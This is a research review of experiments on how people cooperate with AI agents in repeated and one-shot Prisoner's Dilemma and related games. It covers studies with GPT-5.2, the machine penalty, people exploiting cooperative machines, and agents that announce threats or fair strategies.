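| What GRIM prescribes | C | C | C | D | D |
| What TFT prescribes | C | C | C | C | D |
| What ALLD prescribes | D | D | D | D | D |

The participant's moves differ from GRIM in one round, and from TFT and ALLD in two. No strategy on the list fits better than GRIM, and the estimation treats the defection in round 3 as a slip. Yet this participant was not holding the AI to a conditional rule. The published estimates don't show how many of the supposed GRIM players were like this, but since people started nearly all the breakdowns in cooperation, there could be quite a few.

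### Promises and threats

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Anyone counting on GRIM to keep GPT-5.2 cooperating had a good reason to announce it during the pre-play chat, since there would be no later chance. Anwar and Georgalos classified what each side wrote in each conversation, using a program that they checked against human coders. The table shows the percentage of each side's contributions that contained each kind of content.

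| Content | Participant to AI, pre-play | Participant to AI, every round | Participant to human, every round | AI, pre-play | AI, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish | 11 | 2 | 0 | 96 | 64 |
| Any recognisable strategy | 21 | 3 | 3 | 98 | 80 |
| Question about strategy | 34 | 30 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Reasoning about payoffs | 32 | 14 | 6 | 78 | 68 |
| Credibility or reliability | 15 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 13 |

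Only 11% of participants' pre-play contributions contained a threat, and under 4% clearly announced GRIM. (The program misses some of these announcements, so the true figure is probably a little higher.) Twice as many said the participant would always cooperate. By contrast, GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection in almost every pre-play conversation. It usually described something like TFT, and described GRIM about one time in six.

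If either side held its partner to a conditional rule and told the partner so, it was mostly the AI. This might be why one conversation made such a difference, since GPT-5.2's threats gave even people who want only points a reason to cooperate from the first move. Participants may still have had such a rule without stating it. Many of them accepted a plan that GPT-5.2 had already spelled out, and they may have seen no need to repeat its penalties.

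The messages do support the other half of the view, that people reason more when they face a machine. When participants could chat before every round, they wrote about payoffs and credibility more often to GPT-5.2 than to a human, and asked more questions about strategy. Anwar and Georgalos offer a more mundane explanation, which is that GPT-5.2 wrote long strategic messages and people replied in the same style.

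They also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. With chat before every round, cooperation followed 98% of the promises to cooperate if the partner did, once that condition was met. Defection followed threats to punish in 50% of the 108 cases in which the partner had just defected. If these were participants' threats, this result would be a serious problem for the view, because people who forgive half the time are not really playing GRIM.

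But the figures combine messages from participants and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all of them. Going by the shares in the table, it made about 544 of the 558 threats and about 510 of the 520 conditional promises in that treatment. The result mostly describes the AI's behaviour. In half of these cases, it went back to cooperating with someone who had just defected, perhaps because the participant had apologised in the chat or proposed a fresh start.

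There is very little evidence on whether participants themselves followed the rules they stated. In the same treatment, they stated a recognisable rule only 26 times, and their next move followed it in 22 of those cases. The human pairs provide better evidence about human promises, because people wrote every message. In those pairs, people cooperated 85% of the time after promising to, compared with 78% after messages without a promise.

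### Why the conclusion changed

In March, Anwar and Georgalos had only the two treatments in which people chatted with GPT-5.2. For a human comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment by the economists Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, whose payoffs and continuation probability they had copied. By October, they had replaced that comparison with their own human pairs and added the treatment without chat.

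The March case for a defensive mindset rested on the later supergames. These are the estimated shares in percent for people who could chat only before play:

| Supergames | Partner | GRIM | TFT | ALLC | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | AI | 56 | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| All seven | Human | 53 | 38 | 7 | 2 |
| Last three | AI | 49 | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| Last three | Human | 26 | 55 | 19 | 0 |

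Over all seven supergames, GRIM was almost as common between humans as with the AI. A gap appears only in the last three, where people playing each other seem to have moved from GRIM to TFT. With chat before every round, the March figures for all seven supergames even show less GRIM with the AI than between humans (12% and 20%) and more unconditional cooperation, or ALLC (40% and 31%). In the last three, however, ALLC was 71% between humans and only 12% with the AI, where no strategy stood out.

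Looking at late play is reasonable because people understand the game by then. But in the October data, the last three supergames contain only ten rounds per participant, which is little data for estimating the shares of six strategies. The estimates for GPT-5.2 also moved just as much between the full record and the last three supergames, even though the model did not change.

In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, which supplied the human comparison group, each move also had a one in ten chance of coming out wrong, while moves against GPT-5.2 always came out as intended. GRIM does badly when there are errors, so people in the noisy game had a reason to give it up as they gained experience, whoever they were playing, and people facing GPT-5.2 did not. This difference alone could explain the gap in the last three supergames.

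Anwar and Georgalos also argued in March that people learn to trust each other but not an AI. In the last three supergames, average cooperation among Dvorak and Fehrler's participants, who played each other, was 94% or 99%, depending on how often they could chat. When people played with GPT-5.2, it was about 82% in both chat treatments. (These averages differ slightly from the own cooperation rates in the October version, even for the same data, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.) Anwar and Georgalos took this to mean that a cooperative AI doesn't build trust the way a cooperative human does.

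When human pairs in the new study could chat before every round, they cooperated 80% of the time in the last three supergames, slightly below the 83% with GPT-5.2. The 99% cooperation that had made people seem to distrust the AI came from one earlier group of human pairs, who played under somewhat different rules. The new pairs did not come close to that rate, even though they had no errors to contend with.

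In the March version of their paper, Anwar and Georgalos also described conversations with the AI as more transactional and less emotional than those between humans. In the October version, with a different coding scheme and the new human pairs, 19% of what participants wrote to GPT-5.2 before each round was social or emotional, compared with 9% of what they wrote to a human. That difference is not statistically significant, but there is no sign that participants were less emotional with the AI.

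### What the design leaves open

The October comparison is better than the one it replaced, but both treatments in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham. Comparing AI partners with human ones, or chat with no chat, therefore also means comparing two groups of students in two laboratories. A different student body is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could easily explain one of 8. It might also explain why TFT was common with human partners and absent with the AI.

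Only the comparison between pre-play chat and chat before every round was made within one laboratory, and those two treatments differed in the amount of talking as well as its timing. People in the pre-play treatment had three minutes to talk before the first round, while people in the other treatment had two minutes before the first round and ten in total over a supergame of average length. The fall in GRIM from 56% to 12% could reflect the longer conversation, the chance to sort out problems as they arose, or the difficulty of telling strategies apart when most people cooperate.

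No human pairs played without chat, so it is unclear whether the 40% share of GRIM in that condition is unusual. There were also no human pairs with only pre-play chat, the condition in which GRIM was most common with the AI. The closest substitute is Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, where GRIM's share over all supergames was 53%. Perhaps people who make a single agreement and can't revisit it tend to treat any breach as final, whether their partner is a person or an AI.

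These results all come from one model with one set of instructions. GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively, announced a rule and seldom defected first. An AI that defected occasionally would show much more clearly whether people hold it to a strict rule, because they would have something to punish. The experiment also did not ask participants what they expected the AI to do, and Anwar and Georgalos name asking about this as the natural next step. The idea of guarded cooperation is largely a claim about those expectations. The recorded choices would look the same whether a participant cooperated because GPT-5.2 seemed friendly or because it had threatened to retaliate.

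## The view that people exploit machines

A participant who finds GPT-5.2 friendly might return its cooperation or take advantage of it. According to the exploitation view, people tend to take advantage. They expect an AI agent to cooperate but defect anyway because they feel little guilt towards it.

The case for this view starts with how people treat each other when nobody can retaliate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with an anonymous stranger, defecting always gives a player the higher payoff, yet about half of people cooperate. They have no future relationship to protect, so perhaps they would feel guilty about defecting, or they dislike unfair outcomes. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) suggests that guilt and angry looks from other drivers may be enough to keep people considerate in traffic, and notes that a self-driving car can't give such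 looks. If such feelings apply mainly to other people, someone facing a machine has only the payoffs to think about. A machine known for good behaviour is then worse off, because its partners can defect without worrying that it will defect first.

The machine penalty is psychologists' term for people's lower cooperation with a partner they believe is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes it as a recurrent finding, though *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which the penalty disappeared. The penalty alone doesn't show that people exploit machines, because someone who expects a machine to defect will also cooperate less with it. Researchers therefore have to measure people's expectations as well as their behaviour.

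### Trusting a machine and then exploiting it

Karpus and colleagues did this in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people from Amazon's online labour market. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as humans had in the same position. All the games were one-shot, and the first four experiments used these:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation earned 70 points each and joint defection 30 each. A lone defector earned 100 and the partner nothing.
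- In the Trust game, the first player could stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 each and keeping 100 while the first player got nothing.
- Chicken resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma, but joint defection was the worst outcome for both players.
- In the Stag Hunt, joint cooperation earned 100 each and defecting earned a safe 50, so nobody could gain by defecting on a cooperator.

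The table shows what percentage of participants cooperated, and what percentage expected their partner to.

| Game | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74 | 78 | 56 | 55 |
| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 | 79 | 83 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 59 | 52 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | 67 | 70 |
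| Stag Hunt | 86 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners never differed significantly. The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Three quarters of them repaid a human's trust, but only a third repaid the AI's.

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

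The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. Participants could outscore a cooperating AI by defecting, but they had to give up 50 points to do so, and few of them defected.

In the last experiment, the partner could take a risk that offered the partner no extra reward but gave the participant a chance at a better outcome. If the partner took it, the participant could either split the proceeds, for a dollar each, or take two dollars and leave the partner with nothing. In that case, 43% of participants shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was an AI. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves a return, and a machine's as just the result of its programming.

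### Guilt in the United States and Japan

If exploitation depends on guilt, it should vary with how people feel about machines. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier study.

In the Trust game, 56% of second players in Japan repaid the AI's trust, compared with 34% in the United States. Japanese participants repaid a human's trust 66% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at similar rates with a human (41%) and an AI (42%).

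People who had defected on a cooperator also rated how guilty they felt, from 0 to 6. Average guilt for exploiting an AI was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, compared with 1.5 for exploiting a human in the United States. Even the figure for exploiting a human seems low, presumably because the people who would have felt guiltiest cooperated and so never answered as exploiters.

People in Japan may still exploit machines to some extent. Across the two games, 61% of the relevant participants there cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is better evidence that the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI in the Trust game was smaller in Japan, where the difference between countries was statistically significant. Guilt may explain this, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the two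 countries differ in many other ways. The participants in Japan played in the summer of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

In these two studies' main games, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone, so exploiting it hurt nobody. This makes the lack of guilt less surprising. A commercial agent's losses can fall on the company that runs it. When Anthropic's AI shopkeeper gave away a tungsten cube, for example, Anthropic paid for it.

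von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested whether this matters. They first checked the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. Then they had 899 Americans choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one better for the participant and one more generous to the partner. Some played a dictator game, in which the partner has no say. Others played a reciprocity game, in which the partner had first made a kind or an unkind move. The table shows how often people chose the generous division.

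| Partner | Generous choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Human | 29.9 |
| Machine, another participant gets its earnings | 24.3 |
| Machine, its programmer gets its earnings | 23.5 |
| Machine, no information about earnings | 14.5 |
| Machine keeps its earnings | 13.4 |
| Machine, nobody gets its earnings | 9.4 |

People were somewhat less generous when they dealt with another person through a machine, and much less generous when no person benefited. So a large part of people's apparent indifference to machines comes from not caring about losses that no human bears.

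Reciprocity followed the same pattern. People cared more about the earnings of a human who had treated them kindly, and of a kind machine that earned money for a person. When nobody benefited from the machine's earnings, or people had no information about who did, its kindness or unkindness made almost no difference to how much they cared. Someone could still use tit-for-tat (TFT) with such a machine to earn more, but would have little desire to repay it.

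People also seem to believe what suits them. Of the players who had no information, 42% thought that nobody received the machine's earnings, compared with 18% of outsiders who read the same instructions but had no money at stake.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied a case closer to a commercial agent. In their experiment, 2,905 people played five one-shot games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant, who received the resulting money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT made the other person's decision and 56% when the person did. ChatGPT always cooperated. In a game where people chose how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them, they returned an average of 2.35 units out of 6 if ChatGPT had made the decision to trust and 2.55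 if a person had. This gap is much smaller than the one Karpus and colleagues found, as we would expect if people care that a human receives the money, though the games also differed in other ways.

Participants in this experiment also trusted the AI less, which the exploitation view doesn't predict. Only 62% entrusted money to ChatGPT, compared with 74% to a person, and participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative. Some may have defected because they expected ChatGPT to defect. But participants also cared less about equal outcomes when ChatGPT made the decision, so weaker social feeling probably contributed.

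### When exploitation pays

In a repeated game, whether exploitation pays depends on how likely the agent is to retaliate. Take a person in the GPT-5.2 experiment, where the continuation probability (δ) is 0.8, who will either always cooperate or always defect. Always defecting earns an expected 185 points against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, 35 more than always cooperating. Against an agent that plays Grim Trigger (GRIM) or TFT it earns 105, which is 45 fewer. If q is the person's estimate of the chance that the agent's cooperation is unconditional, defection pays when 35q > 45(1 − q), which gives

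q > 45/80 = 0.5625.

For any other continuation probability δ above 0.35, the threshold at these payoffs is 1 − 0.35/δ. It is 0.30 when δ is 0.5 and 0.61 when δ is 0.9, and it never goes above 0.65. Someone who is more than 65% sure that the agent will cooperate no matter what they do therefore earns more by defecting, however many rounds they expect.

A more careful exploiter would defect until the agent retaliates and then go back to cooperating. This still earns 185 points against an agent that always cooperates, and about 127 against a TFT agent, which resumes cooperating after the exploiter does. If TFT is the only alternative to unconditional cooperation, this strategy earns more than always cooperating once q exceeds 0.39. A GRIM agent is harder to test this way because it never cooperates again after a defection.

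So far, the person cares only about points. Now suppose that each time they defect on a cooperating partner, they feel guilt equivalent to losing g points. Against an unconditional cooperator this happens in every round, five times on average, but against a conditional one it happens only once. Defection then pays if (35 − 5g)q > (45 + g)(1 − q), or

q > (45 + g)/(80 − 4g).

If guilt is worth 3 points, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.71. At 7 points, guilt cancels the whole gain from defecting on a cooperator.

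Two people can therefore exploit an AI agent for different reasons:

- One feels 3 points of guilt towards any partner, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a human will cooperate unconditionally and an 80% chance that an AI will. This person exploits the AI because of a belief about its strategy.
- The other thinks the chance is 65% for both, but feels 3 points of guilt towards a human and none towards an AI. This person exploits the AI because of weak social feeling.

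Learning that a human bears the loss might change the second person's mind but not the first's. Convincing evidence that the agent retaliates would stop both from exploiting it. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more if companies and lawmakers publicise that it is benevolent by default. Such publicity could raise q even among people with an ordinary sense of guilt.

Whether a partner's cooperation is conditional makes no difference in a one-shot game. The experiments by Karpus and colleagues used one-shot games, so they are good evidence of weak social feeling but can't show what people believe about an agent's strategy.

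### Exploitation in repeated games

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) compared one-shot games with games of a fixed number of rounds. Their artificial agent behaved like a human and acted on behalf of one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In the repeated game, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent than with a person, and they more often defected while expecting it to cooperate.

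Guilt alone does not easily explain this result, because guilt should matter most in a single round, where there is no retaliation to fear. In repeated rounds, people also have to consider how their partner will respond, so perhaps they thought the agent would be slower to retaliate than a human. The lack of a penalty in the one-shot game conflicts with what Karpus and colleagues found, but it makes sense if people hold back when another person stands to lose.

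*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an older experiment with much longer games, in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. About half of the participants received false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour.

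People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with humans. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game, while cooperation with bots held steady. But telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, so participants don't seem to have arrived intending to exploit the bot. In rounds 2 and 3 they cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether their partner had cooperated or defected before. Defecting more after the partner cooperates looks like exploitation, but doing so after the partner defects looks like guardedness, with people giving machines fewer second chances.

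If participants were trying to exploit the bots, most did it badly, since those who cooperated more with a bot also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), presumably because the bot punished long runs of defection. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had essentially no effect. Either people didn't believe the advice, or money wasn't their main reason for defecting.

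### Single rounds and silent partners

The main reply to the exploitation view is that much of its evidence comes from one-shot games, or games with a known end, in which the players couldn't talk. Karpus and colleagues deliberately chose one-shot games because reputation and conditional strategies in repeated play would have made it hard to tell exploitation from mistrust. This suited their purpose, but it removed the threat of retaliation, which deters exploitation. Dvorak and colleagues likewise caution that their results may not apply to repeated games, where people could correct mistaken ideas about the AI.

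A meta-analysis of 146 studies suggests that the penalty mostly affects generosity and conscience. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) found that people shared less with artificial agents than with humans and felt less moral concern, including guilt. They found no significant difference in how much people relied on their partner under uncertainty, or in their strategic choices in economic games.

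People also seem to notice how a machine plays. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation should occur predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people treat every machine as easy to exploit.

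Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty once people could chat with GPT-5.2. Without chat, many participants defected from the first round, but they weren't necessarily exploiting the agent. Someone who thinks the agent has an 80% chance of always defecting should defect, and so should someone who thinks it has an 80% chance of always cooperating. The experiment can't distinguish between these two people.

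Repetition alone doesn't remove the penalty. It persisted through 50 rounds in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found it only in repeated games. Conversation may matter more because it lets an agent explain how it will respond to defection before anyone defects. Anyone who believed GPT-5.2's threats would put the chance that it cooperates unconditionally well below 0.56, so exploiting it would not look worthwhile.

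## The view that an agent's conduct matters more than its being a machine

A third view holds that people respond mainly to what a partner says and does, so a machine that explains its intentions and keeps its word should get roughly as much cooperation as a person would. If GPT-5.2's threats can make exploiting it look unprofitable, the machine penalty may be due less to partners being machines than to how those machines have behaved in experiments. Many of them were silent, and participants had to guess what they would do.

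On this view, someone deciding whether to cooperate mostly wants to know whether the partner will cooperate too and how it will react to a defection. The view doesn't require anyone to believe that machines have feelings. People learn little about a partner's likely behavior from the label "AI", but they can learn a lot from a conversation or a few rounds of play, so the label should matter most when they have nothing else to go on. Cooperation should change a great deal when experimenters vary the partner's conduct under the same label, and barely at all when they vary only the label.

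### An algorithm that makes threats

Some of the best evidence that conduct matters is older than today's language models. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, started with a learning algorithm called S++. From a description of the game, it works out a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts. Some experts keep to a plan, such as joint cooperation, whatever happens. Others offer the same plan but punish a partner who departs from it until the departure has cost more than it gained, and then renew the offer. (This is a more forgiving relative of Grim Trigger.) Another expert learns the best response to whatever the partner has been doing. S++ then repeats four steps:

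1. Estimate the most that each expert could earn.
2. Drop the experts that can't reach the aspiration level, an average payoff per round that the algorithm treats as achievable.
3. Pick one of the remaining experts and follow it for several rounds.
4. Move the aspiration level towards the payoff actually earned.

Suppose joint cooperation earns 3 points a round and defecting on a cooperator earns 5. If the algorithm's aspiration level is 4, it rules out plain joint cooperation and tries a greedier strategy. If the partner retaliates, the algorithm's earnings fall, and its aspiration level then falls too. Once that level reaches 3, the algorithm can choose joint cooperation again.

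A version called S# also sends messages, chosen from a list of 19. The current expert determines the message as well as the move. When S# begins to follow a punishing expert, for example, it proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. Later messages praise the partner for complying, complain about a defection, or announce that the punishment is over and the partner is forgiven. S# also favours experts that fit the partner's latest proposal, though it gives less weight to partners who don't follow their own proposals.

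In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each other and with the algorithm S#. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated much. In an earlier study without messages, people and S++ reached joint cooperation in less than 30% of rounds. When players could send messages, joint cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. The algorithm sent more threats and other negative messages than people did, while people sent more praise.

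The algorithm S# usually carried out the plans it announced and rarely abandoned mutual cooperation once it had begun. People broke their word and abandoned cooperation more often, and those who abandoned it almost always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if everyone had been as honest and loyal as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#.

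However, the players did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and many could not tell. The study shows that a machine can win cooperation through its conduct when people don't know what it is, but not that people would respond as well to a partner they knew to be a machine. In the silent games run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, telling people that their partner was a bot eliminated its advantage.

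### Cooperative, selfish and fair agents

The experiment in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* combined disclosure with free conversation. Its participants, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with each other or with agents running on GPT-4. Partners changed every round, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the partner 10.

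The agents came in three versions, which differed only in a short role description. The cooperative agent was told to care about both players' payoffs and to help its partner. The selfish agent was told to maximise only its own payoff. The fair agent was told to value fairness and both players' payoffs, but to put its own interests somewhat ahead.

Half of the participants knew for certain whether they were playing with humans or with "intelligent machines". Their results were as follows:

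| Partner | Participants' cooperation, compared with a human partner (points) | Encounters that led to an agreement to cooperate (%) | Agreements the participant broke (%) | Agreements the agent broke (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 75.5 | 45.2 | – |
| Fair agent | −3.8 | 87.5 | 56.8 | 9.6 |
| Cooperative agent | −16.9 | 81.1 | 68.2 | 0 |
| Selfish agent | −26.5 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 71.7 |

Only the fair agent got about as much cooperation as a human partner, with no statistically significant difference between the two. An agent that never broke an agreement got less cooperation than one that broke about one in ten, which is odd if people simply reward partners for keeping their word.

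The agents' promises don't explain the difference, because all three agents declared an intention to cooperate in more than 99% of cases (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, first version).

Self-interest doesn't explain it either. Defecting on a cooperative agent after an agreement earns 80 points instead of 70, a gain of 10. A fair agent breaks 9.6% of its agreements, and when it does, defecting earns 40 instead of 10, a gain of 30. The expected gain from defecting on a fair agent is therefore

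0.904 × 10 + 0.096 × 30 ≈ 12 points.

Someone who cared only about points had slightly more reason to defect on the fair agent.

The surveys suggest that the answer involves what people considered normal. Participants guessed how much others in their group had cooperated and earned a bonus if they were correct. Estimates were highest among those who had met fair agents. Participants who had met cooperative agents were divided, as some expected others to return the agents' generosity and some expected them to exploit it. These guesses predicted participants' own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, but participants made them after playing and may have assumed that others had behaved as they had.

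Participants also rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy and likable than the fair one, but less intelligent. The paper's explanation is that the fair agent resembles people who cooperate willingly but withdraw when others don't. Perhaps people think an agent that looks after its own interests deserves a fair deal, but feel free to exploit one that always gives way, as happened with Anthropic's shopkeeper.

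The paper finds that participants' cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. But this curve pools the three versions of the agent, which also had different aims and wrote different messages, and the experiment didn't vary promise-breaking by itself. Designers therefore can't conclude from it that an agent needs to betray people now and then.

The fair agent's 13-point advantage over the cooperative one may also partly reflect differences between two sets of students, because the participants who knew they were playing with fair agents were in Xi'an and the other three groups in the table were in Kunming. The other half of the participants knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". Among them, those who played with fair agents were again in Xi'an, those who played with cooperative agents were in Taiyuan, and the fair agent's advantage was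 only 4 points, which is not significant.

Two comparisons avoid this problem. In Kunming, people cooperated 17 points less with the cooperative agent than with humans. In Xi'an, where participants had no definite label for their partner, they cooperated only 2 points less with the fair agent than with humans. So it is fairly clear that being cooperative is not enough for an agent to get as much cooperation as a human, but less clear that being fair works much better.

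Communication doesn't always close the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov had people play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a language model, and let half of them communicate first. Communication increased cooperation with both kinds of partner by about the same proportion. People cooperated often with the language model, but still about 10 to 15 percentage points less than with a human. If communication helps every partner equally, people will cooperate more with a machine that talks than with a silent one, but less than with a person who talks.

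### Groups with one AI member

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested the effect of the label in groups of three people and a bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the four players. Each token contributed was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who contributed it, so the game is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

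Some groups believed the bot was human, and others knew it was an AI. In both cases, the bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The final sample had 236 participants.

The label made almost no difference. Average contributions in the two conditions were within half a token of each other, and a formal test, which the researchers added after registering their plans, ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is too small.

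But the bot's strategy made no significant difference either. People contributed about as much alongside a bot that gave nothing as alongside one that gave everything, which doesn't fit well with the view that conduct matters more. This is probably because players saw only the group's total after each round. They responded to the group, but they couldn't tell which member had been generous or selfish. The August 2026 version of the paper therefore limits its claim to groups with anonymous, aggregate feedback, and warns that people may react differently to an AI whose own contributions they can see.

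The human majority may have mattered too. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game of the same type. Players cooperated less with partners they assumed to be machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation, but they still cooperated less with assumed machines. This difference disappeared only when players could do both.

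### Changing the label without changing the conduct

Two more experiments directly test the effect of labelling a partner as an AI or a human, and their results conflict. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the partner was an AI or a human, and either cooperative or not. As the view predicts, when the partner proposed cooperation and kept its word, about 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether the partner was an AI or a human.

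Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds with each of three partners, supposedly a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score, yet the label significantly affected how much people cooperated. The study is small, and meeting all three partners in turn may have encouraged people to treat them differently. Using the same model also doesn't guarantee the same moves. If someone is a little warier of a language model and defects early, the model may defect in return, and a small difference in attitude can grow into a large difference in cooperation.

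The table sorts the main studies by whether the partner's conduct stayed the same when the label changed.

| Study | Same conduct under each label? | Cooperation with the machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | Yes, on average | Lower in most games |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Yes, same algorithm | About 10 points lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, same model | Differed by label |
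| *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* | Yes | Similar if the partner was cooperative |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Yes, same bot strategies | Less than 5 tokens' difference out of 100 |
| *Overcoming the Machine Penalty* | No | 4 to 27 points lower, depending on the agent |
| Niszczota and colleagues | No | 10 to 15 points lower |
| Anwar and Georgalos | No | About 8 points higher with chat before every round |

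Only studies that keep the partner's conduct the same under the human and machine labels can isolate the label's effect, and they don't support the strongest form of the view. When people played with a single partner without communicating, they often treated a supposed machine differently from a supposed human that behaved the same way. The label mattered little when the partner made promises and kept them, or when nobody could identify the machine's contribution.

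Similar cooperation rates are hard to interpret when partners differ in both label and conduct. GPT-5.2 seldom defected first, while participants' human partners cooperated in only 76% of rounds. People cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with human partners. That difference could arise if GPT-5.2's steadier conduct raised cooperation by 15 points and its being a machine lowered it by 7.

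The missing experiment would let people talk freely with the same agent, labelled a machine for some and a human for others. That would mean lying to some of them, which experimental economists generally refuse to do. A comparison involving the fair agents in Xi'an is a rough substitute. Participants who knew they were playing with machines reached an agreement and kept it in 38% of encounters, compared with 34% for those who knew only that their partners were machines or humans. Disclosure doesn't seem to have reduced cooperation, but participants without a definite label tended to guess correctly that they were facing a machine, so disclosure may not have changed beliefs much.

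### Similar rates, different behaviour

A result of "no difference" can also hide differences that cancel out. People cooperated at similar rates with humans and with the labelled fair agents, but they got there by different routes. They reached agreements with the fair agents 12 points more often, then broke them 12 points more often. Multiplying the share of encounters with an agreement by the share of agreements that participants kept gives

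- with humans: 0.755 × 0.548 ≈ 41%;
- with fair agents: 0.875 × 0.432 ≈ 38%.

The paper's significance tests imply that people reached agreements with each other about 80% of the time, not 75.5%, but the pattern is the same. Participants rated the fair agents as far more trustworthy than the humans but were still more willing to break their word to the agents. This looks a lot like exploitation, which the overall cooperation rate doesn't show.

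Besides comparing averages, Mutzner and colleagues estimated how strongly people responded to the rest of the group. In groups with a labelled AI, participants gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had given in the previous round. The estimate for groups with a supposed human was 0.02 lower, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.14 to 0.11. People in those groups could have ignored the others' contributions, or responded almost twice as strongly as people in the AI groups. The formal equivalence test covered only how much people gave, so the experiment leaves open whether the label changed how much their giving depended on what others gave.

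## Does cooperative play show which strategy a person follows?

Someone who cooperates with an AI agent for five rounds may be following either of two strategies. A guarded cooperator expects the agent to retaliate against a defection and is ready to retaliate if the agent defects. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate whatever the agent did, and this strategy seemed very common when people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round. The two strategies lead to different play only if the agent defects, which GPT-5.2 seldom did.

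### Why joint cooperation reveals so little

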